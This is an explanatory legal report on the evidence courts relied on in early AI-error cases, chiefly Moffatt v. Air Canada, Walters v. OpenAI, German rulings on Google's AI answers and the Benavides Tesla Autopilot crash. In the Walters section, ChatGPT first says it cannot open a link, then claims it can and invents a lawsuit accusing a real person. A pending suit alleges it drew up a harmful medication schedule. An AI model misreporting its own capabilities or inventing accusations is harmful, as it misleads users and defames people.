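# The Evidence Courts Relied On in Early Cases About AI Errors

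## What counts as a decided case, and what must a court be shown?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer customers' questions, steer cars, draft legal papers and help officials decide who gets a visa. People harmed by these systems' errors may go to court, and in roughly the last ten years courts in several countries have begun to rule on these disputes. Each ruling addresses both what happened and who legally owes what to whom. Courts must establish what happened from evidence, and the company that built or ran the AI system holds most of it.

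Four kinds of dispute come up repeatedly. Some people sue because a chatbot gave a false answer. Others sue a carmaker after a crash involving driver assistance, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to supervise at all times. Judges also deal with invented citations, which are references to nonexistent court rulings that a language model (the software behind chatbots) has presented as real. Specialists call such false output a hallucination. Finally, people challenge decisions that an algorithm made or influenced, such as those on a visa, an insurance claim or a prison sentence.

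A case is decided on a point once a court, tribunal or jury has ruled on it. A lawsuit that has only been filed, or that the parties settled, is not a decided case. News coverage often fails to distinguish them, so it helps to follow a single claim through the courts and see when anyone examines the evidence.

### One claim from complaint to appeal

Suppose a small brewery asks the chatbot on an equipment supplier's website whether a certain valve seal can withstand hot caustic cleaning fluid. The answer is yes. The seal fails, the beer spoils, and the brewery loses $90,000. The supplier is based in another state and the sum exceeds $75,000, so a US federal court can hear the claim.

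The brewery begins by filing a complaint, a document that sets out what happened and what the brewery wants. It also takes on the burden of proof, the duty to convince the court of a fact. The standard in civil cases is usually "more likely than not", which American judges call a preponderance of the evidence and Canadian judges a balance of probabilities. At this point nobody has tested the claims in the complaint. On October 14, 2026, eight US state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share large identical passages. Repeating an allegation in eight complaints does not make it stronger evidence.

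The supplier may answer the complaint, generally within 21 days, or it may first move to dismiss it. If it moves to dismiss, the judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this standard in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) to a mother's claims against a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's death, and let part of the case go forward. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quoted the judge's holding that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The ruling decided a legal question for that lawsuit but did not establish that the app had a defect, because nobody had yet had to produce evidence of one.

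If the court does not dismiss the brewery's complaint, the case moves to discovery, the stage when each side can require the other to hand over documents and data and to answer questions under oath. Some countries call this disclosure. In US federal courts, a request must be relevant to the claim and proportionate to it.

The brewery will want the supplier's stored copy of the conversation, the model version running that day, the product data it drew on, complaints from other customers, and any pre-launch tests. Much of this may be hard to get. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a circular problem in which a claimant must justify a request for internal records but often needs those records to do so. They looked at 24 proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets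 DNA samples, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A company may also have updated or retired the model since the event. If the supplier bought its chatbot from a software firm, that firm is not a party to the suit and has stronger protection against demands for access than a party would.

If a party fails to produce evidence without good reason, a court may draw an adverse inference, which is an assumption that the evidence would have hurt that party. Rivers (2024) drew one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian small-claims tribunal's ruling on a chatbot's false answer about fares, when the airline offered no evidence of what the discounted fare would have been. US federal judges face a stricter rule when a party has lost electronic data that it had a duty to keep. Before telling a jury to assume that the lost data was unfavorable to that party, the judge must find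 that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data.

Expert admissibility concerns whether the jury may hear an expert's opinion. In US federal courts, the judge decides this under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, applying what lawyers often call the Daubert test, after a 1993 Supreme Court ruling. The party offering the expert must show that the witness is qualified, the method is reliable and the testimony is helpful.

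*Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses*, as reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has since 2023 expressly required the party offering an expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements, including sufficient facts or data and a reliable application of the method to the case. As gatekeeper, the judge decides only whether the testimony is admissible. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), a case about a fatal crash in a car on Autopilot, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida stressed that a judge may not exclude experts for lack of credibility, since cross-examination is the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. Some state courts apply the older Frye standard, under which the relevant scientific community must generally accept the technique.

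In the brewery's case, an engineer might ask the chatbot the same question two hundred times and count the wrong answers. If the supplier changed the model between the error and the test, it will object that the engineer tested a different system. The judge must then decide whether the change makes the test too unreliable for the jury to hear or only weakens it, in which case the supplier's lawyer can raise the objection in front of the jury.

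Either side may also ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. The judge now looks at documents, sworn statements and testimony, not just allegations as on a motion to dismiss. The judge still draws reasonable inferences in favor of the party resisting the motion and may not decide which witness is more credible. So if the brewery's manager swears that the chatbot answered yes and the supplier's log shows a no, the case goes to trial. If the brewery has no evidence that anyone relied on the answer, it loses without a trial. A claimant who defeats the motion has shown that a reasonable jury could agree with the claim but has not yet proved it.

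At trial the jury, or the judge if there is no jury, hears the evidence the judge has admitted and decides which account is more likely true. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must agree unanimously unless the parties arrange otherwise. A judge who decides a case alone gives reasons, but jurors answer the questions on a form, usually without explaining their answers. After a jury trial, one can therefore list the evidence the jurors heard but seldom prove which of it persuaded them.

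The losing side may appeal. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public information service, an appeal court works only from the trial record. It hears no witnesses, takes no new evidence, and generally overturns findings of fact only if they were "clearly erroneous". A log that nobody asked for in discovery will therefore not help the brewery on appeal.

Smaller tribunals use a shorter process. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt* decided the case on written material, without an oral hearing, and its statute allows it to accept evidence that a court would exclude. It did make findings, but no expert testified and no one cross-examined a witness.

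### How small the sample is

According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of US civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. The parties can settle as late as the jury's deliberations. Settlement terms often stay private, evidence exchanged in discovery does not become part of the trial record, and a party that settles gives up its right to appeal.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia*, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings, which covered several families' suits. No court in *Garcia* decided whether the app was defective.

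Settlements may also skew the sample. Cen and colleagues observed that when courts did compel disclosure and it revealed clear flaws in a system, the parties often settled. If that holds generally, the published rulings leave out many of the cases where internal records were most damaging to the company.

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, made the broadest count so far. They searched a government archive of US federal court opinions up to April 2026 and kept 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. Of these, 217 concerned AI used in the legal process, mostly parties filing AI-generated documents, and 135 concerned intellectual property. Only 38 dealt mainly with harmful conduct such as negligence, and 22 with discrimination and bias.

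These figures give only rough proportions at best. They count opinions rather than lawsuits, and they leave out state courts, foreign courts and jury verdicts. The search also required its keywords to appear in an opinion's first ten pages. The first ten pages of the 98-page *Benavides* order mention Autopilot and driver assistance but not artificial intelligence or machine learning, so such a search would miss it.

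Decided cases are scarce except on invented citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings on AI-hallucinated content in court. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 12, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal-software vendor Vaquill. Charlotin includes some rulings in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed and leaves out fake citations that have nothing to do with AI.

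For the other disputes, the material is mostly single rulings by trial courts and tribunals, which other judges are free not to follow. Appeal rulings exist, but the ones that Cen and colleagues discuss at most length, from California, New Jersey and Wisconsin, arose in criminal prosecutions and concerned DNA software and a program that scores the risk of reoffending. The reasoning in those rulings does not necessarily apply to a customer misled by a chatbot.

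### What a claimant must prove

A court judges an alleged AI failure under a legal theory that the claimant chooses. Each theory has its own list of facts, called elements, and the claimant must prove all of them.

Negligent misrepresentation covers careless false statements that cost somebody money. In *Moffatt*, Rivers listed five elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the statement was untrue or misleading, the defendant made it carelessly, the claimant reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. The brewery would use this theory, but might have the most trouble proving reasonable reliance if the supplier's own data sheet, one click away, gave the correct answer.

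Defamation law protects reputation. The claimant must show that the publisher made a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, was at fault, and caused harm, although the law presumes harm for some grave accusations. In the United States, a private person must usually show at least carelessness, while a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Fault is awkward to show when software composed the sentence and no employee read it before it reached the user, because the claimant then has to look for fault in how the company built, tested or corrected the system.

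Defective product design is the main theory in the driver-assistance cases. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. American courts differ on what makes a design defective. Some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether its risks outweighed its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design that the maker could have used. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the defect and that the link between them is close enough for the law to recognize, which lawyers call proximate cause. A distracted driver complicates both questions. In its motion for summary judgment in *Benavides*, Tesla argued that there was no evidence of a defect and none that Tesla had proximately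 caused the injuries.

### Occurrence, cause and responsibility

Under any of these theories, a court may ask three questions about an AI error. The first is occurrence, or whether the error happened, for example whether the chatbot gave the alleged answer or the car failed to brake. The second is cause, or why the system made the error. The third is responsibility, or who must answer for the error. This includes the legal issue of causation, which is whether the error led to the claimant's loss.

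In the brewery's case, a screenshot or a stored conversation would prove that the error occurred. The cause would take much more work to prove, since the model might have made up the rating, drawn on an outdated data sheet, or confused two seals with similar part numbers. Responsibility might fall on the supplier, on the firm that sold it the chatbot, or partly on the brewery for not checking.

A court can often decide who is responsible without knowing what caused the error. In *Moffatt*, Rivers noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, but still held it liable. In disputes over invented citations, the judge mainly needs to know that the cited ruling does not exist and who submitted it. Design-defect claims usually require more evidence, because the claimant has to connect the injury to some feature of the product. In challenges to algorithmic decisions,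 the person may be seeking the reason for the result.

Sometimes the cause cannot be established, whatever the parties disclose. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators examined the crash in detail. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), even an inquiry that detailed may not show whether the fault lay in human oversight, the programming of the sensors or the AI system as a whole. A court must still decide such a case, and the claimant loses if they had to prove the cause.

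## What evidence decided the cases over false chatbot answers?

Two rulings on false chatbot answers came after both sides had submitted evidence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (British Columbia, February 2024), a customer won back part of an air fare. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia, May 2025), a radio host lost a defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. Both rulings depended heavily on what the reader of the false answer believed and had reason to believe, and neither depended on why the software erred. Air Canada submitted almost no evidence about its chatbot, while OpenAI submitted a great deal.

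### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the airline's reduced rate for bereaved relatives. In answer to a question, the site's chatbot said that people who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using an online refund form. Moffatt bought the outbound ticket the same day and the return ticket on November 16, and applied for the refund on November 17. Airline employees later explained that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

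Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and emailed it to the airline on February 5, 2023. Three days later, a representative conceded that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The screenshot and emails went into evidence and together proved that the error had occurred. The most useful evidence was the representative's concession, written months before the hearing.

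Air Canada's best evidence was a screenshot of part of its "Bereavement travel" page. The chatbot's answer linked to that page, where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, was not persuaded, because the airline had not explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission".

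Moffatt had to prove carelessness, among other elements, but the file held little evidence about it. There were no test results, no account of how the airline checked the chatbot's answers, and no record of who or what had composed them. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care because the chatbot contradicted the web page and nothing in the file explained the contradiction. Evidence of regular checks would have given the tribunal something to weigh in the airline's favor. Without a record of how the answers were composed, nobody can say whether the error was a hallucination or a sentence that a person wrote for a fixed script.

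On the issue of reliance, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have taken a last-minute trip at full fare, because Moffatt's conduct matched that account. Moffatt had looked into bereavement fares before booking, telephoned the airline about the likely discount, applied for the refund within a week and kept pressing for it.

Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, the published contract between an airline and its passengers, but did not file the relevant part. A party that raises a contract as a defense has to prove what the contract provides, so the defense failed. Moffatt's only evidence for the price of a bereavement ticket was a telephone call in which a representative had put it at approximately $380 each way. The airline denied every allegation in general terms and offered no figure of its own, although it was best placed to know the price. Rivers drew an adverse inference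 against the airline on this point and accepted Moffatt's figure as the fare's market value.

The award then followed by subtraction. These are the tribunal's figures, in Canadian dollars:

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | 695.00 | 681.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 |
| Tax | 37.86 | 97.26 |
| **Total paid** | 794.98 | 845.38 |
| Bereavement fare | 380.00 | 380.00 |
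| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 |
| Tax | 22.11 | 58.13 |
| **Total owed, according to the tribunal** | 474.23 | 505.25 |

Rivers put the amount paid at $1,630.36 and the amount owed at $979.48, and awarded the difference of $650.88. With interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees, the airline had to pay $812.02. Rivers made two ten-dollar errors, both against Moffatt. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, and the outbound flight at the reduced fare was $464.23, so on the tribunal's own figures the award should have been $670.88. The airline also wanted credit for a $200 coupon, but Moffatt denied accepting it and the airline had no evidence otherwise, so Rivers made no deduction.

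### The invented lawsuit

The Georgia case began on May 3, 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to summarize a new lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organization on whose board he sat, had sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT described a different suit, in which the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling its money. No such suit existed, and Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation on June 5.

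OpenAI moved to dismiss the case, but in January 2024 the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let it continue, in a single paragraph that gave no reasons. Discovery then produced the kind of record that *Moffatt* lacked. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructed the conversation from a log with numbered rows and from Riehl's deposition (pretrial testimony under oath).

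Riehl first pasted sections of the real complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation, entered a web link to the complaint and asked for a bulleted list of its accusations. The reply was that the software had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again, with no other text, and got a summary of a suit against an unnamed treasurer for embezzlement. He asked again whether the software could read the link. This time the answer was yes, and the new summary named the defendant as Mark Walters. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters and received one. He looked up the case number ChatGPT had supplied and found an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, the reply gave September 2021 as the model's knowledge cutoff, about twenty months before the foundation sued. Riehl then called Gottlieb, who told him the story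 was made up, and he did not publish it.

The brief also listed the warnings Riehl had received. He accepted OpenAI's terms of use when he opened a free account in January 2023 and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the conversation. The terms advised users to evaluate the accuracy of any output, including by human review. A permanent line below the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Riehl admitted that he had received "flat-out fictional" responses before.

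On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists three grounds for the ruling: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no damages. Cason said the first was enough on its own, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

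### Did the journalist believe it?

Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the person. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Judge Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who knew of earlier fictional responses and had seen the disclaimers, would not have taken the output as fact "without attempting to verify it". The judge also relied on Riehl's admission that he knew the output was false, based on his knowledge of the lawsuit and about an hour and a half of further research.

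Riehl's testimony was mixed. OpenAI quoted him calling the summary "not accurate" and "nonsensical". *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) cites other passages from the same deposition, in which Riehl called the statements "very convincing" and testified, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He had asked his business partner what to do, and the partner thought the accusation could be true. Riehl was certain it was false only after speaking to Gottlieb. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that the output described a different lawsuit against Walters.

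If the case had depended only on what Riehl thought that day, Walters would have had a fair argument that it should go to a jury, because courts draw reasonable inferences in favor of the party opposing summary judgment. The objective test made that argument harder. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* says the reasonable-reader standard that Cason applied allows "time for reflection". Under that standard, an hour spent doubting the statement and looking things up is part of reading it, not proof that it conveyed a fact.

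The two notices inside the conversation were more specific than the disclaimers. According to the order, as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in which the foundation filed its complaint. Walters answered that Riehl had testified he did not believe the notice about internet access, since later replies contradicted it, and that the cutoff date applied to the real suit against Ferguson, while Riehl by then was reading about an invented one.

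The log partly supports the second answer. The accusation appears in rows 8 and 10, more than a dozen rows before the cutoff notice OpenAI relied on, so the notice could not have influenced Riehl's first reading. OpenAI's expert drew the opposite conclusion from the inconsistencies. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports his testimony that the output "contained clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". The log mattered more than either lawyer's description of it because it shows the order in which Riehl saw the accusation and the notice.

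Walters's best legal argument was that disclaimers prove little by themselves. He cited a Georgia decision that labeling a novel "fiction" did not protect its publisher if readers could reasonably take a passage as fact about a real person. He added that OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public as a research tool, and that people expect facts from a research tool. A warning attached to every answer also doesn't help a reader tell which answers are false. These points would seriously weaken a ruling based on disclaimers alone, but Cason also relied on Riehl's experience, the notices in the conversation, and the real complaint, which Riehl already had.

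### What would a careful company have done?

The second ground was fault, and Walters lost on it largely for lack of evidence. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, described how the company trains its models on very large amounts of data and then adjusts them with human feedback to reduce hallucinations. He also reported that checking each answer for accuracy before a user sees it is not technically feasible. The brief's statement of facts presents evidence of OpenAI's methods, effort and high benchmark rankings, but it includes no figure for how often GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version Riehl used, made false accusations against real people.

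Walters called no expert who could have pressed that point. In his brief, he relied on White's own report to show that OpenAI knew of the problem, and on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". On ordinary negligence, he argued only briefly that OpenAI had not denied being negligent and that a jury should decide the question. The first point was mistaken, because OpenAI had argued under a separate heading in its brief that the claim failed even under a negligence standard. Cason found no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, and none that OpenAI had fallen short of them.

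Instead Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was itself careless. According to ABA Journal, his lawyer said at the hearing that a prudent man would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". Cason answered that this amounted to strict liability, because any developer that ran a language model would have to pay for every mistake, however careful it had been.

The answer is right that the rule, as Walters put it, amounts to strict liability, because precautions would not change the outcome. If OpenAI had used every precaution known in May 2023 and the model had still produced the false embezzlement claim, OpenAI would be liable under his rule because it knew that errors were possible and released the model anyway.

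A narrower version of the argument is ordinary negligence. A claimant may argue that the risk was large enough, and a particular remedy cheap enough, that a careful company would not have released the product in that form. The company can win by showing that the risk was small or that the remedy would not have worked. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) describes a brief that suggested a similar approach. In it, a New York University law clinic urged the judge to reject both parties' "all-or-nothing" positions and ask whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the harm.

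In the chat log, ChatGPT first responded to the web link by correctly saying that it could not read the document. An expert could have started from that reply and tested whether some change available at the time would have made the model repeat it when the user entered the same link again. Nobody ran this test, so the ruling does not settle how a court should treat evidence that such a change would have worked.

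The failed attempts to reproduce the error are weak evidence in either direction. On May 4, the day after the conversation, Riehl and Walters each retyped Riehl's original prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation. OpenAI used this to present the error as a momentary misstep. Language models generate text partly by chance, so a couple of attempts without the error show that it was not certain to recur, but not whether it appears once in ten conversations or once in a million.

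The post on Goldman's blog raises another problem with Judge Cason's reasoning. Cason credited testimony that OpenAI leads the industry in reducing errors. If courts measure care against industry practice, the largest developer more or less sets its own standard, and smaller firms may find that standard hard to meet.

Cason also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to show actual malice (knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard of it) by clear and convincing evidence. Walters argued that OpenAI plainly knew its product made things up, because it kept warning users about it. He compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it may not be true. OpenAI replied that actual malice must be judged by the particular statement, and that no employee had known of this one before Riehl saw it.

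If general awareness that a chatbot makes errors is enough for actual malice, each added warning makes the developer more liable. If someone must have known of the particular sentence, the makers of a fully automatic system can almost never be at fault for what it first generates, however reckless they were. Cason avoided both extremes by looking at OpenAI's conduct, and found that its efforts to prevent errors and warn of them ruled out actual malice.

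The third ground, damages, rested on Walters's own words. He testified that he had suffered no harm, and discovery turned up text messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" from the lawsuit. Georgia law also requires claimants to request a correction before they can recover punitive damages, and Walters had not done so. He argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and nobody could withdraw a statement from a finished chat session. When Walters's lawyer questioned an OpenAI witness, Derek Chen, OpenAI would not disclose whether it had taken steps to stop ChatGPT from repeating the accusation. The judge's summary does not address this point in Walters's favor.

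### Why the warning worked for OpenAI and the link did not work for Air Canada

Moffatt and Riehl could both have checked the chatbot's answer quickly, since the correct policy was one click away for Moffatt and Riehl had the real complaint. The tribunal held that Moffatt did not need to check, while the judge held that any reasonable person in Riehl's position would have done so.

Part of the explanation is legal. Negligent misrepresentation protects people who act on false statements, so Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot's answer was central to the claim. In a defamation case like Walters's, the law protects the person the statement describes, and the reader is only a witness to what it conveyed. Riehl's doubts therefore weakened Walters's claim, even though Walters had taken no part in the conversation.

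Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refund rules to a customer on its website, and no outsider could have known those rules better than the airline. ChatGPT was summarizing someone else's lawsuit for Riehl, who sat on the board of the organization that had filed it. Riehl knew what the suit was about before he asked, whereas Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot because they didn't know the rule. OpenAI could also prove, with screenshots and account records, which warnings Riehl had seen and when. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal's reasons mention the link in the chatbot's answer but no warning that the chatbot might be wrong.

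This also explains why courts treated fault differently. A court does not need an expert to see that a company's refund instructions should match its refund policy, so the contradiction between two parts of one website was strong evidence of carelessness. A general-purpose model can generate a sentence about anybody, and what care requires in that situation is a technical question on which a court will want evidence.

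No tribunal has decided, in a case like Moffatt's, whether a line reading "this chatbot can make mistakes" would have protected Air Canada. Rivers's reasoning gives some reason to doubt it, since customers would still have to check one part of the website against another. *Walters* is equally limited in the other direction. The same warnings might not have been enough if the reader had been a loan officer who had never heard of the Second Amendment Foundation and turned Walters down for a mortgage. That reader would have had no prior knowledge to draw on, and there would have been no admission that nobody had suffered any harm. Products have also changed, and a company whose chatbot searches the web cannot rely on a notice that it has no internet access.

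### German courts and Google's AI answers

Two German courts have ruled against Google over AI-generated search answers, giving much less weight to what the reader believed. Both cases were applications for an interim injunction, an urgent order for which the applicant only has to show that the facts are credible and does not yet have to prove them fully.

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable for certain claims about a publishing house that appeared in AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays with its search results (LG München I, *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026*, 2026). The court prohibited Google from asserting or spreading the claims, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that one claim wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams and operating under shifting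 names.

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists the court's reasons: AI Overviews use their own wording, they contain claims that appear in no source, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave the victims without a remedy. The second reason rests on evidence that the court could check by comparing the summary with the pages it drew on. If a claim was missing from all of them, Google could not attribute it to another author, and nobody had to explain how the model had produced it. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google contested the ruling.

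The Aachen Regional Court dealt with a case of mistaken identity. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's account of the decision, describes a doctor and professor who had left a university hospital at the end of June 2026. On August 28, a colleague pointed out that searching for the doctor's name with the German word for suspension from work produced a long text in AI Mode, the part of Google's search that writes full answers. The text described the doctor as having been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment-court cases. All of this concerned a different former professor.

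The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter of September 15 also failed, and a new search with other terms brought up similar text. The court then granted the injunction. It treated Google as a *Störer*, a German legal category for someone who contributes to a violation without being its author. A *Störer* is usually liable only after failing to act on notice. This is a weaker basis than the direct liability found in Munich, and it gives the dated letters far more weight. No such letters existed in the Georgia case, because OpenAI first learned of the error when Walters sued.

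### Suits that no court has yet tested

Other defamation suits have not reached the point where a court weighs the evidence. On July 24, 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge took the allegations as given. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, sued Google in March 2025, and its case has no reported ruling on the evidence. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* lists other American suits that settled or went to arbitration, where any findings would normally stay private.

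The wrongful-death suits are at a similar point. The best known, Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, ended in the settlement of January 2026. In an early ruling, the judge had declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, called the analysis cursory in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) and asked for guidance from an appeal court.

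New complaints against OpenAI keep arriving. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization representing families, announced three more on October 16, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping their daughter alive. These remain allegations, and as of early December 2026 there is no reported trial or ruling on the merits in any of the death suits against OpenAI.

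### Who gets the chat records?

All of these suits will need the chatbot conversations as evidence. The largest dispute over access so far arose in a copyright case, in which The New York Times and other news publishers obtained orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. A court refused to reconsider. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed that December, argued that the conversations contain private and even legally privileged material from users who are not part of the case and have no chance to object. It called the handover one of the largest transfers of personal information a federal court had ever ordered.

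Most of the privacy objection does not apply to a family that wants only one dead relative's records. The claim in *Walters* needed only a handful of conversations, all by people involved in the case. But a claimant who wants to prove how often a model makes a certain kind of error, a figure missing from *Walters*, may need to examine other people's conversations, and then the privacy objection applies in full. Running the same prompts many times on the same version of the model would avoid this problem, if the developer has kept that version.

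From November 2024, part of the record in *Walters* was under seal, which closed it to the public but not to the parties. The New York University clinic asked the court to open it, and neither side objected. In April 2025, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County unsealed it in *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) because nobody had shown a harm to privacy that clearly outweighed the public interest.

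## What did the car's own data show in the Key Largo crash, and why did it come out late?

Moffatt could prove what Air Canada's chatbot had answered with a screenshot. After a car crash, the equivalent record is in the car's computers and on the manufacturer's servers, and the injured person usually controls neither. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, the most detailed recording reached Tesla within minutes of the crash. The plaintiffs asked for the recording in May 2023, and Tesla said it did not have it. They obtained it in October 2024, when a hacker working for them recovered a copy from the wrecked car's computer.

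### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

The two sides agreed on most of the facts of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set them out in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued on June 26, less than three weeks before trial.

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which held the car to 45 mph on roads of that kind, but he then pressed the accelerator and brought it up to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign, through a T-shaped intersection and into the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon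 Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee admitted his part at once, telling the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or eleven seconds at 62 mph. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with him and also sued Tesla. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla partly responsible and awarded $243 million, a verdict that Judge Bloom upheld the following February, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

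### The parts of a driver-assistance system

Autopilot has two main functions. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car behind a slower vehicle in the same lane, and Autosteer keeps the car centered in its lane. McGee's car also had Forward Collision Warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead, and Automatic Emergency Braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent.

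Another component senses whether the driver's hands are on the steering wheel. If they aren't, it displays messages and sounds chimes. After repeated warnings, it locks the driver out of Autopilot, which the court papers call a strikeout. The driver can clear a strikeout by shifting into Park and back into Drive.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, which means the driver must supervise it throughout. Each Level 2 system also has an operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed it for, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads".

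The software did not enforce that limit, and drivers could use Autopilot on two-lane county roads. Fortune (2025) reported at the start of the trial that the plaintiffs argued Tesla should have geofenced Autopilot, meaning programmed it to work only in approved places. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had recommended a similar safeguard to six carmakers after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla did not respond. Tesla maintained that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had rejected the NTSB's advice, and that at Level 2 the driver decides where to use the system.

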